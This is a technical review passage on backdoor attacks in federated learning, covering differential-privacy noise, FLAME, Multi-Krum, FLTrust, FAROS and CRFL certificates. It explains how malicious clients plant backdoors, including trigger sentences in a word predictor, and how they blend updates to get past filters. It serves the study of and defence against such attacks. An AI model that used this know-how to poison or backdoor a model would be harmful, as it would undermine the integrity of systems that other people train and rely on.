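In a model with a million weights, the norm of the noise vector is about 1,000 times σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. A σ of 0.025 therefore gives a norm of 25, five times the norm of the largest update that a clipping bound of 5 allows. In a round of 30 clients, one client can move the averaged model by at most 0.17, so the noise moves it about 150 times further. Under DP-FedAvg with a noise multiplier *z* of 1, the norm of the noise for the same model exceeds the clipping bound *M* unless more than 1,000 clients take part.

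Training still works despite the added noise because the noise has no preferred direction. Its typical size along any one direction fixed in advance is only σ, and it partly cancels over many rounds, while useful updates keep pointing roughly the same way. A malicious client's updates also keep pointing roughly the same way, so their effect can survive the noise too.

The other calculation compares the two over time. Over *T* rounds, a malicious client that takes part every time can push the averaged model by *TM/n* in one direction. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so along that direction its standard deviation is $\sqrt{T}\,zM/n$. The ratio of the push to the noise is

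$$\frac{TM/n}{\sqrt{T}\,zM/n} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{z}$$

which exceeds 1 once *T* is greater than *z*². The clipping bound and the size of the round cancel out. With *z* = 1 the push matches the noise after a single round. With *z* = 2.5 it overtakes the noise in the seventh round, and after 25 rounds it is twice as large. Doubling the noise makes the attacker wait four times as long, but it also doubles the disturbance to honest training in every round.

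The privacy guarantee also depends on the ratio *T/z*². Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) calculate ε for *PVBRF-ID*, a system for detecting intrusions at oilfield sites, with a formula that depends on the rounds and the noise only through this ratio when clients take part in every round. At *T* = *z*² and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε = 5.3, which lets one client make a backdoor about 200 times as likely. The guarantee therefore becomes weak at about the point where the attacker's push begins to exceed the noise.

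Noise hides malicious clients for much longer when they participate rarely. If a round contains *a* malicious clients on average, their push overtakes the noise after about (*z/a*)² rounds. In the language model with 763,430 users and 5,000 per round, a single malicious user takes part about once in 153 rounds. With *z* = 1, that user's push would need about 23,000 rounds to match the noise, but training lasted only about 5,000. Ten colluding users would need about 230 rounds. Noise can therefore hide a lone attacker in a large population, but not a modest group of attackers or a member of a small consortium who takes part in every round.

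The calculation ignores corrections by honest clients, which can stop the malicious pushes from adding up. Honest training also repairs some of the damage done by noise. The calculation fits best where honest clients don't change the relevant weights. In the word predictor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights represent individual words, and honest clients seldom change the weights for words in a rare trigger sentence. Even if the malicious pushes add up to more than the noise, the backdoor may not work, because that depends on how far the attacker has to move the model.

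The assumption of independent noise also fails for newer private training methods. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) studies noise correlated across rounds, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. Less noise then accumulates in the model, which improves accuracy but leaves less noise to mask an attacker's steady push, so the limit of *z*² rounds does not apply.

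### Two early experiments with opposite verdicts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested participant-level (also called user-level) differential privacy in 2018. They used the Reddit word predictor with 1,000 clients per round and ten trigger sentences whose endings the attacker chose. The attacker knew the clipping bound and scaled its updates to stay within it. They measured the attack's success after one round in which a fixed share of the clients was malicious.

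The backdoor remained effective once the attacker controlled at least 50 clients, or 5% of the round. With a clipping bound of 15 and a noise level of 0.1, it still succeeded 25% of the time. Bounds low enough or noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The study concluded that differential privacy protects against backdoors only at the expense of the main task.

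The simple calculation agrees with the result at a noise level of 0.1. Fifty clients with a bound of 15 can move the average of 1,000 updates by 0.75 in one round, more than seven times the noise along that direction. But the noise test covered only the five of the ten sentences that were easiest to plant, because the backdoored models for the others exceeded the bound. How easy a sentence is to plant depends on its words. In a separate measurement, an update that made the model suggest "delicious" had a norm of 53 when the sentence ended in the common word "is" and 27 when it ended in the rarer "tastes". Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping hurt the attack more than noise did, because planting the backdoor increases an update's norm.

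A year later, Sun and colleagues judged noise more favourably. In their digit experiment, a clipping bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the backdoor further with little loss of clean accuracy.

It is unclear how much noise Sun and colleagues added. Their text gives a variance of 0.025, which means σ = 0.158, but the figure caption gives σ = 0.025. If they added the noise to the average of the 30 updates, the noise multiplier was 0.95 based on the text or 0.15 based on the caption. They describe their noise as smaller than the level used for real privacy guarantees, and 0.95 would be close to that level, which suggests that the caption is right.

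If σ was 0.025, the malicious client's maximum push in the first round was almost seven times the noise along its own direction, so the noise cannot have helped by hiding the push. More likely, it disturbed all the other weights the backdoor relied on. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that an attacker who trains gently finds a backdoored image model close to the current global model, and that most models immediately around the backdoored one do not contain the backdoor. Random noise could easily move the model out of such a small region. Honest clients then restore the main task but have no reason to restore the backdoor. This explanation remains a conjecture, since neither experiment tested it.

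Several differences between the experiments explain the opposite verdicts:

| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Next-word prediction | Handwritten digits |
| Malicious share of a round | 5% for an effective attack | 3.3% |
| Clipping bound with noise | 15 | 5 |
| Largest malicious push in one round | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Correct examples held by honest clients | Unlikely for the chosen endings | Yes |
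| Measurement | After one round | Over many rounds |

The shares of malicious clients are fairly close, but the looser clipping bound let Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attackers move the model more than four times as far in a round. Digit recognition is also easy enough that a model can lose some accuracy and remain useful, while a word predictor that is right less than a fifth of the time loses quality quickly. In the digit experiment, honest clients' correctly labelled 7s worked against the backdoor, whereas few honest users are likely to type text that counters an advertisement for a restaurant in Astoria. Sun and colleagues showed that a small amount of noise can help where clipping and honest data have already weakened an attack, which is compatible with noise failing against a well-placed sentence in a language model.

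### Who should add the noise?

In 2020, Naseri and colleagues compared noise added by the server, noise added by the clients, clipping alone and weak differential privacy. Their main experiments ran for 300 rounds, with one malicious client in each round. The server's version followed DP-FedAvg. In the clients' version, each client clipped the effect of every training example and added noise at every step of its training. This protects single records rather than a client's whole contribution, so the same ε does not mean the same privacy in the two versions.

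They report that both versions defend better than clipping or weak differential privacy. For digits, their summary sets an attack success rate of 6% with server noise against 37% with clipping and 16% with weak differential privacy. But the 6% comes from a clipping bound of 3 and the other two from a bound of 5. Matching the bounds, which they list in an appendix, gives a different picture:

| Task and clipping bound | Clipping only | With small noise | With server noise for privacy |
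|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 | 7% | – | 6% (ε = 3) |
| Digits, 5 | 37% | 16% | 38% (ε = 8) |
| Photographs, 10 | 26% | 14% | 8% (ε = 2.8) |
| Reddit comments, 10 (mean of three endings) | 64% | 57% | 43% (ε = 1.2) |

For digits, the private noise gave no protection beyond clipping at either bound, and it lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to 78% at a bound of 3 and 83% at a bound of 5. The noise did improve protection for photographs and Reddit comments, but it lowered clean accuracy by about six points for photographs and from 20% to 16%, a fifth of the original accuracy, for the word predictor.

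By the formula for σ, the private noise on the digit model at a bound of 5 should have been about 0.21, eight times the 0.025 of weak differential privacy, yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often. This is hard to explain, though stronger noise might also hamper the honest training that would otherwise wear the backdoor down. It is uncertain, however, how much noise the experiment used. Taken literally, the printed algorithm would give an absurd noise level of 500, because it divides *zM* by the probability of selecting a client instead of by the number of clients. The paper repeats the confusion between variance and σ for small noise. The figures for digits are therefore weak evidence about how protection changes with the amount of noise.

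Small noise adds little when many clients are malicious. With half of 100 clients malicious in every round, it reduced the attack's success on digits only from 47% to 42%, and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. On photographs, the attack's success fell from 68% to 60%. This is what one would expect if the effect of malicious updates builds up over rounds and soon exceeds the noise.

Noise added by the clients reduced accuracy more than noise added by the server. On the digit task, ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10%, but clean accuracy fell to 62% according to one passage and 69% according to another. At ε = 7.5, clean accuracy recovered to 82%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time, more often than with clipping alone. On photographs, ε = 2.5 held the attack's success rate to 10% with a clean accuracy of 67%, eleven points lower than with server noise at a similar success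 rate.

When clients add the noise, the defence also depends on the attacker's cooperation. A malicious client that controls its software can leave the noise out, and Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor was then more successful than with no defence. They attribute this to noise restricting what honest clients can learn, which gives more influence to a client that trains without it. *Your Privacy My Cloak* also found that attackers who add the noise succeed less often than those who skip it, though the noise can help hide their updates from filters. Noise added by the server avoids this problem, but clients have to trust the server to add it.

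### What the noise costs in accuracy

More recent measurements show that a model can tolerate some noise but loses accuracy quickly beyond that. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) trained a model to recognise people's activities from motion sensors, with ten clients and a clipping bound of 1. Accuracy was 94.4% without noise, 93.0% at a noise level of 0.1 and 89.6% at 0.2, but only 66.5% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1. In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging and several variants on photographs of skin lesions fell from about 76% to 65% as the noise grew, which is a large loss for a medical classifier that may never be attacked.

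The choice of model matters too. On CIFAR-10, *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) reports 52% to 53% accuracy for DP-FedAvg after 70 rounds with VGG-16, an older image network. *DP-FedPGN* (2025) reports 58% to 62% for improved private methods with a small network. *DP-FedAdamW* (2026) reports 88% for DP-FedAvg with Swin-Base, a much larger and newer network. The privacy settings and the division of data among clients differ, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the model, but they suggest that the heavy losses in early experiments need not apply to current large models. On a harder task with 100 classes, a noise multiplier of 1 reduced Swin-Base's accuracy only slightly, but multipliers of 1.5 and above reduced it much more.

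None of these accuracy measurements includes a backdoor, so they show how much accuracy is lost to noise but not how well noise defends against an attack. In a recent test that did include a backdoor, on Aljumaily and colleagues' ten-site system, noise alone left the backdoor's success rate at 99%.

Companies with enough users can nevertheless deploy models with formal privacy guarantees. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) mentions Google's launch of a language model with a user-level guarantee, the first such launch for a model trained on user data. Google used a related measure of privacy, and the standard conversion gives an ε of about 9 at δ = 10⁻⁹. That allows one user to make an outcome about 8,000 times as likely, so it is a very weak guarantee against backdoors, though smaller values of ε can give robustness certificates.

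With the same clipping bound and noise multiplier, a round with 20 hospitals needs 250 times the noise level of a round with 5,000 phones. A federation this small cannot reduce the noise by enlarging the round, because it has no more hospitals to add.

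## Does filtering out suspicious updates first allow less noise?

A server that removes the most suspicious updates before averaging may need less noise to counter any malicious updates that remain. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) builds a defence on this idea. In every round, the server filters the updates, clips those it keeps, and adds noise to their average. It sets both the clipping bound and the noise level based on the lengths of that round's updates.

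### The steps of FLAME

The filter compares directions. For every pair of clients, the server calculates the cosine distance between their updates:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert_2}$$

The distance is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for two that point in opposite directions. Boosting an update doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't affect these distances. The printed algorithm compares whole local models, and boosting does affect the distances between those, but the explanation in the text is about updates.

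The server then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points close together and marks the rest as outliers. FLAME accepts only a group that contains more than half of the clients. Earlier filters sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. Attackers could defeat these filters by planting several backdoors at once, since some malicious updates were then likely to be grouped with honest ones.

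Next, the server sets the clipping bound *M* to the median norm of all *n* updates, including the rejected ones. As long as most clients are honest, this median lies within the range of honest norms, even if the filter has wrongly rejected some honest clients. The server clips the *L* admitted updates to *M*, averages them and adds Gaussian noise to every weight at the level

$$\sigma = \lambda M, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

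This noise level falls during training as honest updates become shorter, but unlike the noise in DP-FedAvg, it does not fall as more clients take part in each round.

### An example with five updates

Suppose a model has only two weights, so each update can be drawn as an arrow with a length and an angle. Clients A to D are honest, but D has unusual data. Client E is malicious and has scaled up its update.

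| Client | Length | Angle | Cosine distance to B | Filter | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0° | 0.02 | admitted | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 10° | 0 | admitted | 1.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 20° | 0.02 | admitted | 1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 60° | 0.36 | rejected | – |
| E | 12.0 | 120° | 1.34 | rejected | – |

With five clients, the group must have at least three members, and A, B and C form a tight group. The median of the five lengths is 1.5, so the server shortens C's update to 1.5 and leaves A's and B's unchanged. The average of the three updates has a length of 1.22 and an angle of 11°. With λ = 0.01, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 to each weight.

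Plain averaging would have produced an update of length 2.53 at 95°, almost entirely because of E, so the defence has worked. But the average of the four honest updates lies at 24°, while FLAME's result lies at 11° because it excludes D.

Suppose E instead sends an update of length 1.5 at 30°. It is as close to C as B is, so the filter admits it, and clipping leaves it unchanged. The filter still excludes D as an outlier, so E makes up a quarter of the average, rather than the fifth it would have made up without the filter. E's update is only 10° from an honest one, but at length 1.5 that gives it a component of 0.26 at right angles to the honest direction. In a model with millions of weights, the attacker can choose from a great many perpendicular directions.

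### Does the noise argument hold?

Nguyen and colleagues call a model backdoor-free if its training is sufficiently differentially private, because such training would produce nearly the same model from poisoned data as from clean data. The required noise is proportional to the sensitivity, which is the most that changing one item of data can alter the result. The server has no data to measure sensitivity with, so FLAME uses the median norm instead.

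If filtering and clipping reduce the sensitivity, less noise is enough. The proof of this step covers linear models, whose output for an input *x* is

$$w\cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between the weights and the input. A backdoor that turns the weight vector or lengthens it can change the output a great deal. Filtering removes the updates that turn it furthest and clipping limits how much the others can lengthen it, so what remains should be less sensitive.

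For neural networks, Nguyen and colleagues offer an experiment in place of a proof. They trained a model to detect attacks in the network traffic of household devices, with 100 clients of which 40 were malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Noise level σ | Noise only | After filtering | After filtering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 100% |
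| 0.08 | 3.5%, 67% | 0%, 67% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54% | 0%, 66% | 0%, 88% |

Without the other steps, removing the backdoor completely took a noise level of 0.10, which reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. After filtering, 0.01 was enough. However, in a separate test on this dataset, the filter admitted only honest updates, so there was probably no backdoor left for the noise to remove. The table has no row without noise to check this. The comparison shows that noise matters little when the filter succeeds, but it doesn't test attacks that get past the filter.

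A test with 200 clients provides better evidence. Eighty of the clients were malicious and varied their poisoned data so that their updates blended in with honest ones. About two thirds of the updates that the filter accepted were malicious. The backdoor succeeded every time with filtering alone, but never when clipping and noise were added. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, although the test did not separate its effect from that of clipping.

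FLAME's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the word "backdoor-free" suggests. The experiments used λ = 0.001 for photographs and word prediction and 0.01 for device traffic, which correspond to ε between 395 and 4,191. Even at ε = 395, the guarantee allows one changed item to make an outcome more than 10¹⁷¹ times as likely. An ε of 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ would require λ = 4.8, at least 480 times as much noise as the experiments used. The standard proof of the formula for λ holds only for ε below 1. It also covers only one round and one changed item, whereas FLAME's threat model allows attackers to control almost half the clients in every round.

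Using the median norm *M* as the sensitivity is also an assumption. The derivation replaces $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the sensitivity of client *i*'s model, with *M*². If every sensitivity were equal to *M*, this quantity would be *M²/n*, so the substitution would add more noise than necessary. But nothing establishes that a neural network's sensitivity is near the norm of its update. The filter also lets one client affect which other clients the server admits and where the median lies, so that client's influence on the average can exceed the *M/L* that clipping alone would allow.

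In the photograph model, which has 2.7 million weights, λ = 0.001 gives a noise vector about 1.6 times as long as the clipping bound *M*. But the noise's typical size along any one direction is only 0.001*M*, while one of 100 admitted clients can push the average by 0.01*M*, ten times as far. If noise this weak removes backdoors, it probably does so by disturbing the other weights they depend on, as with weak differential privacy, rather than by hiding the client's push.

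FLAME also assumes that most clients in each round are honest, which is a stricter condition than most clients in the population being honest. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, about 3% of rounds contain five or more malicious clients. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the filter admitted every update when exactly half were malicious, and the defence failed when more than half were.

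The other assumption is that every malicious update either stands out enough for filtering or clipping to handle it, or is small enough for the noise to neutralise it. The linear proof does not show that every malicious update fits one of these cases. FLAME therefore gives no certificate, which would be a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction.

### The original results

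In the 2021 experiments FLAME did well against every backdoor attack tried. Constrain-and-scale, the attack with the widest tests, penalises the malicious model during training for straying from the global one. Each cell again gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Attack | Task | No defence | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit word prediction | 100%, 22.6% | 0%, 22.3% |
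| Constrain-and-scale | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 81.9%, 89.8% | 0%, 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100%, 100% | 0%, 99.8% |
| Trigger split over several clients | Photographs | 93.8%, 57.4% | 3.2%, 76.2% |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | Photographs | 42.8%, 84.3% | 4.0%, 79.3% |
| Norm-bounded attack | Photographs | 56.1%, 68.8% | 0.5%, 65.1% |

Clipping and noise without a filter did worse than FLAME against the constrain-and-scale attack. On photographs they also stopped the attack, but clean accuracy was 78.9%, thirteen points lower than with FLAME. On the other two tasks they reduced accuracy, and the backdoor still succeeded 14% to 15% of the time. These results support the claim that filtering can save accuracy in practice, at least for attacks the filter detects.

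The way FLAME sets its parameters also mattered. Fixed settings (two groups in the filter, a clipping bound of 1.0 and a noise level of 0.01) left an attack success rate of 52% on photographs, with a clean accuracy of 60%. In the same setting, FLAME had an attack success rate of 0% and a clean accuracy of 90%. When there were no attackers, training with FLAME took 1.67 more rounds on average than training without it, and at most four more. All these figures come from FLAME's developers, who reimplemented the competing defences.

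### Multi-Krum and FLTrust

Multi-Krum keeps updates that lie close to one another. It extends Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed for training in which up to *f* of *n* participants may send anything. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages the *m* updates with the lowest totals. Krum uses only the nearest neighbours because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that chose the update closest to all the others. One would send an extreme update that drags the centre of the group away, and the other would send an update at the new centre. In the five-client example with *f* = 1 and *m* = 4, Multi-Krum rejects only E and keeps D, whose unusual direction matters less because its length is ordinary. The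 server has to set *f* in advance, and Krum's proof requires 2*f* + 2 < *n* and assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

Multi-Krum has a guarantee, but of a different kind from a certificate. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analysed a slight variant that tolerates any number of malicious clients below half the total. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses Multi-Krum itself and bounds the squared distance between its output and the honest average by a multiple of the variance among honest updates. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the 80 lowest-scoring updates kept, its formulas put the worst-case multiple between 1.3 and 4.4. An attacker can therefore move the model further when honest clients' updates differ more. The bound does not rule out a backdoor, which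 may need only a small change to the model.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares each client's update with a reference update from the server, instead of relying on agreement among clients. The server produces this reference by collecting a small clean dataset and training on it in every round, as a client would. The more a client's update deviates from the reference in direction, the lower its trust score. The server then scales all the updates to the same length and averages them, weighted by trust score. An attacker therefore gains nothing by boosting an update, and the server needs no clipping bound. Nguyen and colleagues count the need for clean data as a limitation, and a federated server often has no representative data of its own.

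### FAROS and settings that follow the updates

Wan and colleagues observe in their survey that detection usually depends on a well-chosen threshold. A threshold that suits one attack or one division of data among clients may fail for another. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Scope, a 2025 filter that exaggerates differences between updates before grouping them. Scope raises the size of each entry in a normalised update to a fixed power and keeps the sign. With a power of 2, an entry three times as large as another becomes nine times as large. A high power exposes subtle backdoors but also makes honest clients with unusual data look suspicious.

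FAROS chooses the power *φ* anew in each round. The server calculates how far each normalised update is from their average in cosine distance and takes the variance of these distances, *D*. It then sets

$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-cD}$$

where *c* controls how quickly the power falls. If the updates lie close together, *φ* is near its maximum and small differences become visible. If they are widely spread, *φ* is near 1 and the scaling does little.

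The server then looks for a trustworthy centre among the updates. Scope starts its group from a single update, which may be the wrong one. FAROS instead averages the updates closest to all the others, then admits a preset number of clients whose updates are nearest to that average.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS on CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, with 200 clients, 20 per round. Against model replacement on photographs, the attack success rate was 65.2% without a defence, 1.6% with Scope and 0.5% with FAROS, at almost the same clean accuracy. For backdoors on rare inputs, the paper's table and text disagree. On photographs, the table gives 5.1% for Scope and 2.7% for FAROS, but the text gives 4.7% for FAROS. On digits, the rate falls from 16.1% with Scope to 3.8% with FAROS in the table, but only from 6.1% to 5.8% in the text. FAROS seems to improve on Scope, but these discrepancies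 make the size of the improvement uncertain. Against rare-input backdoors, the adaptive power and the new centre each did worse than Scope when used alone, and better only when combined.

FAROS is also less adaptive than its description suggests, because the server still has to choose the maximum power, the decay rate *c*, the size of the central group and the number of clients to admit. It also still needs a majority of honest clients. A wide spread may come from an attack or from varied data, and *D* cannot distinguish the two. FAROS normalises updates only to compare them and averages the originals without clipping or noise, so a boosted update that passes the direction test would enter the average at full length. Hu and colleagues did not compare FAROS with FLAME, so it is unknown whether a more adaptive filter could replace FLAME's clipping and noise.

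### What filtering costs honest clients with unusual data

Unlike a clipped client, a rejected one has no influence in that round. If its data stay unusual, the filter may keep rejecting it, so that the model never learns from it. The research behind Krum treats this exclusion almost as intended. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the work by Blanchard and colleagues, lists biases in local datasets among the failures to withstand, alongside software bugs and attackers. That makes sense when every machine in a data centre should see the same kind of data, but much less sense when the clients are hospitals with different patients.

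FLAME rejects many honest clients. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, only 22% of the updates it rejected were malicious on the Reddit task, 24% on photographs and 60% on device traffic. If 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the filter rejected all ten, a figure of 22% would mean that it also rejected about 35 honest clients.

These losses barely show in average accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues made the clients' image sets more and more different until each client had images of only one class. The filter no longer identified the malicious updates, yet the backdoor still failed and clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. But they measured this in a round close to convergence, when the model had already learned from all the clients, so the result does not show what happens to clients that the filter rejects from the start.

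Rejecting honest clients can also help the attacker, as in the second version of the five-client example. Nguyen and colleagues criticise competing filters for removing so many honest updates that the malicious share rises. The same happened to FLAME when malicious updates blended in, making up 40% of the round's updates but about two thirds of those admitted. FLTrust avoids a vote among clients but gives less weight to honest clients whose data differ from the server's clean dataset, so whoever assembles that dataset decides what counts as normal.

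### The conflict with secure aggregation

All these filters compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Zero-knowledge proofs solve this problem for clipping, but judging whether an update's direction is suspicious requires comparing it with other clients' updates or with a reference.

One way round this is to compare the updates in encrypted or divided form. Multi-Krum suits this fairly well because it chooses updates using only the distances between pairs of them, which come to 4,950 numbers for 100 clients. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds a secure aggregation protocol around Multi-Krum. FAROS would probably be harder to adapt because the server must raise every entry of every update to a power that changes each round.

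Nguyen and colleagues designed a private version of FLAME that, like PINE, splits each update between two servers. The servers jointly calculate the distances, then cluster, clip and average the updates, using a simpler clustering algorithm to save time. The simpler algorithm hardly affected accuracy, but the joint calculation made the server's work up to about a thousand times slower. For the Reddit model with 100 clients, one round took about six hours, so a thousand rounds would take more than eight months. Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because phones are often offline.

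## What does the CRFL certificate prove, and under which assumptions?

FLAME stopped the attacks it was tested against, but it gives no certificate. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), short for certifiably robust federated learning, introduced the first general method for issuing certificates in federated learning. Its guarantee covers a single test input. If the malicious clients altered their training examples by less than a computed amount, the trained model gives that input the same label as a model trained without the attack would.

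In every round, the CRFL server clips the weights of the global model, rather than the clients' separate updates, and adds Gaussian noise to those weights. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and classifies each input by a vote among them.

### Randomised smoothing

A small change to a neural network's input can abruptly change its prediction. Randomised smoothing replaces the single prediction with a vote. In its original form, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input many times, classifies each noisy version and returns the most common label. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so vote shares change only gradually as the input moves, and a small change cannot remove a clear majority.

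How small the change must be follows from the vote. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSB*, give the standard formula, which Cohen and colleagues proved. If the leading class has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the input with an L2 norm below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.90σ.

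Smoothing the input protects a sound model against small changes to an image, but it does little against a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explains that the method assumes the model classifies most nearby inputs correctly, while an attacker who influenced training can make it misclassify all of them. If the model still detects a trigger through the noise, it assigns nearly every noisy version to the attacker's class, and the formula then certifies the wrong label.

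To defend against backdoors, the noise has to be added to something that the attacker influenced during training. Qiao and colleagues describe RAB, a method for centralised training that adds noise to both the training set and the test input. It needs many models, each trained on a different noisy version of the data. A federated server has no training data to add noise to, and repeating federated training hundreds of times would be impractical. Xie and colleagues instead add noise to the trained weights, which is called parameter smoothing. This requires only one training run, and making noisy copies of the model afterwards takes almost no computation.

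### What the server does in CRFL

In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then shrinks the resulting weights $w_t$ if their L2 norm exceeds the model clipping bound ρ, and adds noise:

$$\tilde w_t = w_t\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\rho}{\lVert w_t\rVert_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The clients start the next round from $\tilde w_t$. Clipping and adding noise require only the aggregated model, so with plain averaging CRFL works under secure aggregation, unlike filters that compare updates.

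Clipping the model restricts a single client much less than clipping its update. With ρ = 10, a boosted update could still move the model from one side of the permitted ball to the other, a distance of 20, in one round. CRFL clips the model because its proof requires a limit on how far apart two models can be.

At test time, the server clips the final model, draws 1,000 noisy copies of it and counts their votes on the input. Because 1,000 copies give only an estimate of the true vote shares, the server lowers its estimate for the leading class and raises its estimate for the runner-up. Xie and colleagues set the error tolerance, the accepted probability that the true shares lie outside these corrected estimates, at 0.001. If the leading class is no longer ahead after the correction, the server issues no certificate for that input.

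### From poisoned examples to a changed vote

The proof compares two training runs, one with the poisoned examples and one with the clean originals, and follows the difference between them from the attack to the vote.

It begins with the round in which the attack takes place. Suppose malicious client *i* alters a share $q_i$ of the examples in each batch, and each alteration has the norm $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$. Let *L* be the largest change in the gradient, the direction of a training step, per unit of change in an example. With a local learning rate of $\eta_i$, one step of training separates the poisoned local model from its clean counterpart by at most $\eta_i q_i L\lVert\delta_i\rVert$. If the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough, further steps don't enlarge a separation that already exists, so after $\tau_i$ steps the total is at most $\tau_i$ times as large. The client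 boosts its update by $\beta_i$, and the server gives it a share $s_i$ of the average. With *k* malicious clients, the global model shifts by at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i L\lVert\delta_i\rVert, \qquad c_i = s_i\,\beta_i\,\tau_i\,\eta_i\,q_i$$

The constant in the published bound leaves room for twice this shift.

The server then adds noise, which turns each of the two models into a cloud of possible models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart from samples. It is 0 if they are identical, and for two Gaussian clouds with noise level σ and centres a distance *d* apart it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The divergence after the attack round is therefore at most

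$$\frac{2k}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(c_i L\lVert\delta_i\rVert\right)^2$$

Later rounds without an attack can only reduce the divergence between the attacked and clean runs. Clipping keeps both models within ρ of the origin, so they are never more than 2ρ apart, and the noise distributions around them always overlap to some extent. Where they overlap, either run could have produced the same noisy model, so part of the attack's effect is lost. The share of probability that does not overlap is at most $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, and each clean round multiplies the bound on the divergence by this factor.

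What remains is to find out how much divergence the vote can absorb. The attack can have changed the label only if the two classes at least tie in the clean run's vote. Starting from shares of $p_A$ and $p_B$, the tie that needs the least divergence gives both classes a share proportional to $\sqrt{p_A p_B}$ and leaves the proportions among the other classes unchanged. Its divergence from the original vote is

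$$-\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

If the two leading classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, and the other classes share the remaining 0.2, the divergence to the nearest tie is 0.316. At that tie, the two leading classes each have probability 0.36. Any attack whose divergence stays below 0.316 leaves the label unchanged.

Using the divergence makes the certificate slightly less precise. For a single Gaussian shift, a divergence limit of 0.316 allows the model to move by 0.79σ, while the standard smoothing formula would allow 0.90σ for the same vote.

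### The certified radius

If all malicious clients make alterations of the same size, setting the two quantities equal gives the certified radius, the size below which no alteration can change the label:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2k\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i^2\;\left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\right)^{T-t_a}}}$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds and $t_a$ is the round of the attack. Xie and colleagues also let ρ and σ vary from round to round, which replaces the power with a product of different factors. They describe the certificate at the level of features, samples and clients. If the size of the alteration is fixed, the same inequality limits the share of poisoned examples or the number of malicious clients.

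In an invented example, one of 20 equally weighted clients is malicious and multiplies its update by 20, which exactly cancels the averaging. It takes 10 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons half of each batch, so *c* = 0.05. With *L* = 3 and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, and assuming later rounds don't enlarge the radius, the radius is 2.65σ, or 0.027 at σ = 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, nearly 40 times the certified radius.

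The formula also shows what changes the radius, starting from this example:

| Change | Effect on the radius |
|---|---|
| Twice the noise level, same vote shares | doubles |
| Twice the boost, local steps, learning rate or poisoned share | halves |
| Two malicious clients, each as strong as the first | halves |
| Two malicious clients that divide the boost between them | none |
| Vote shares of 0.9 and 0.05 | grows by about 54% |

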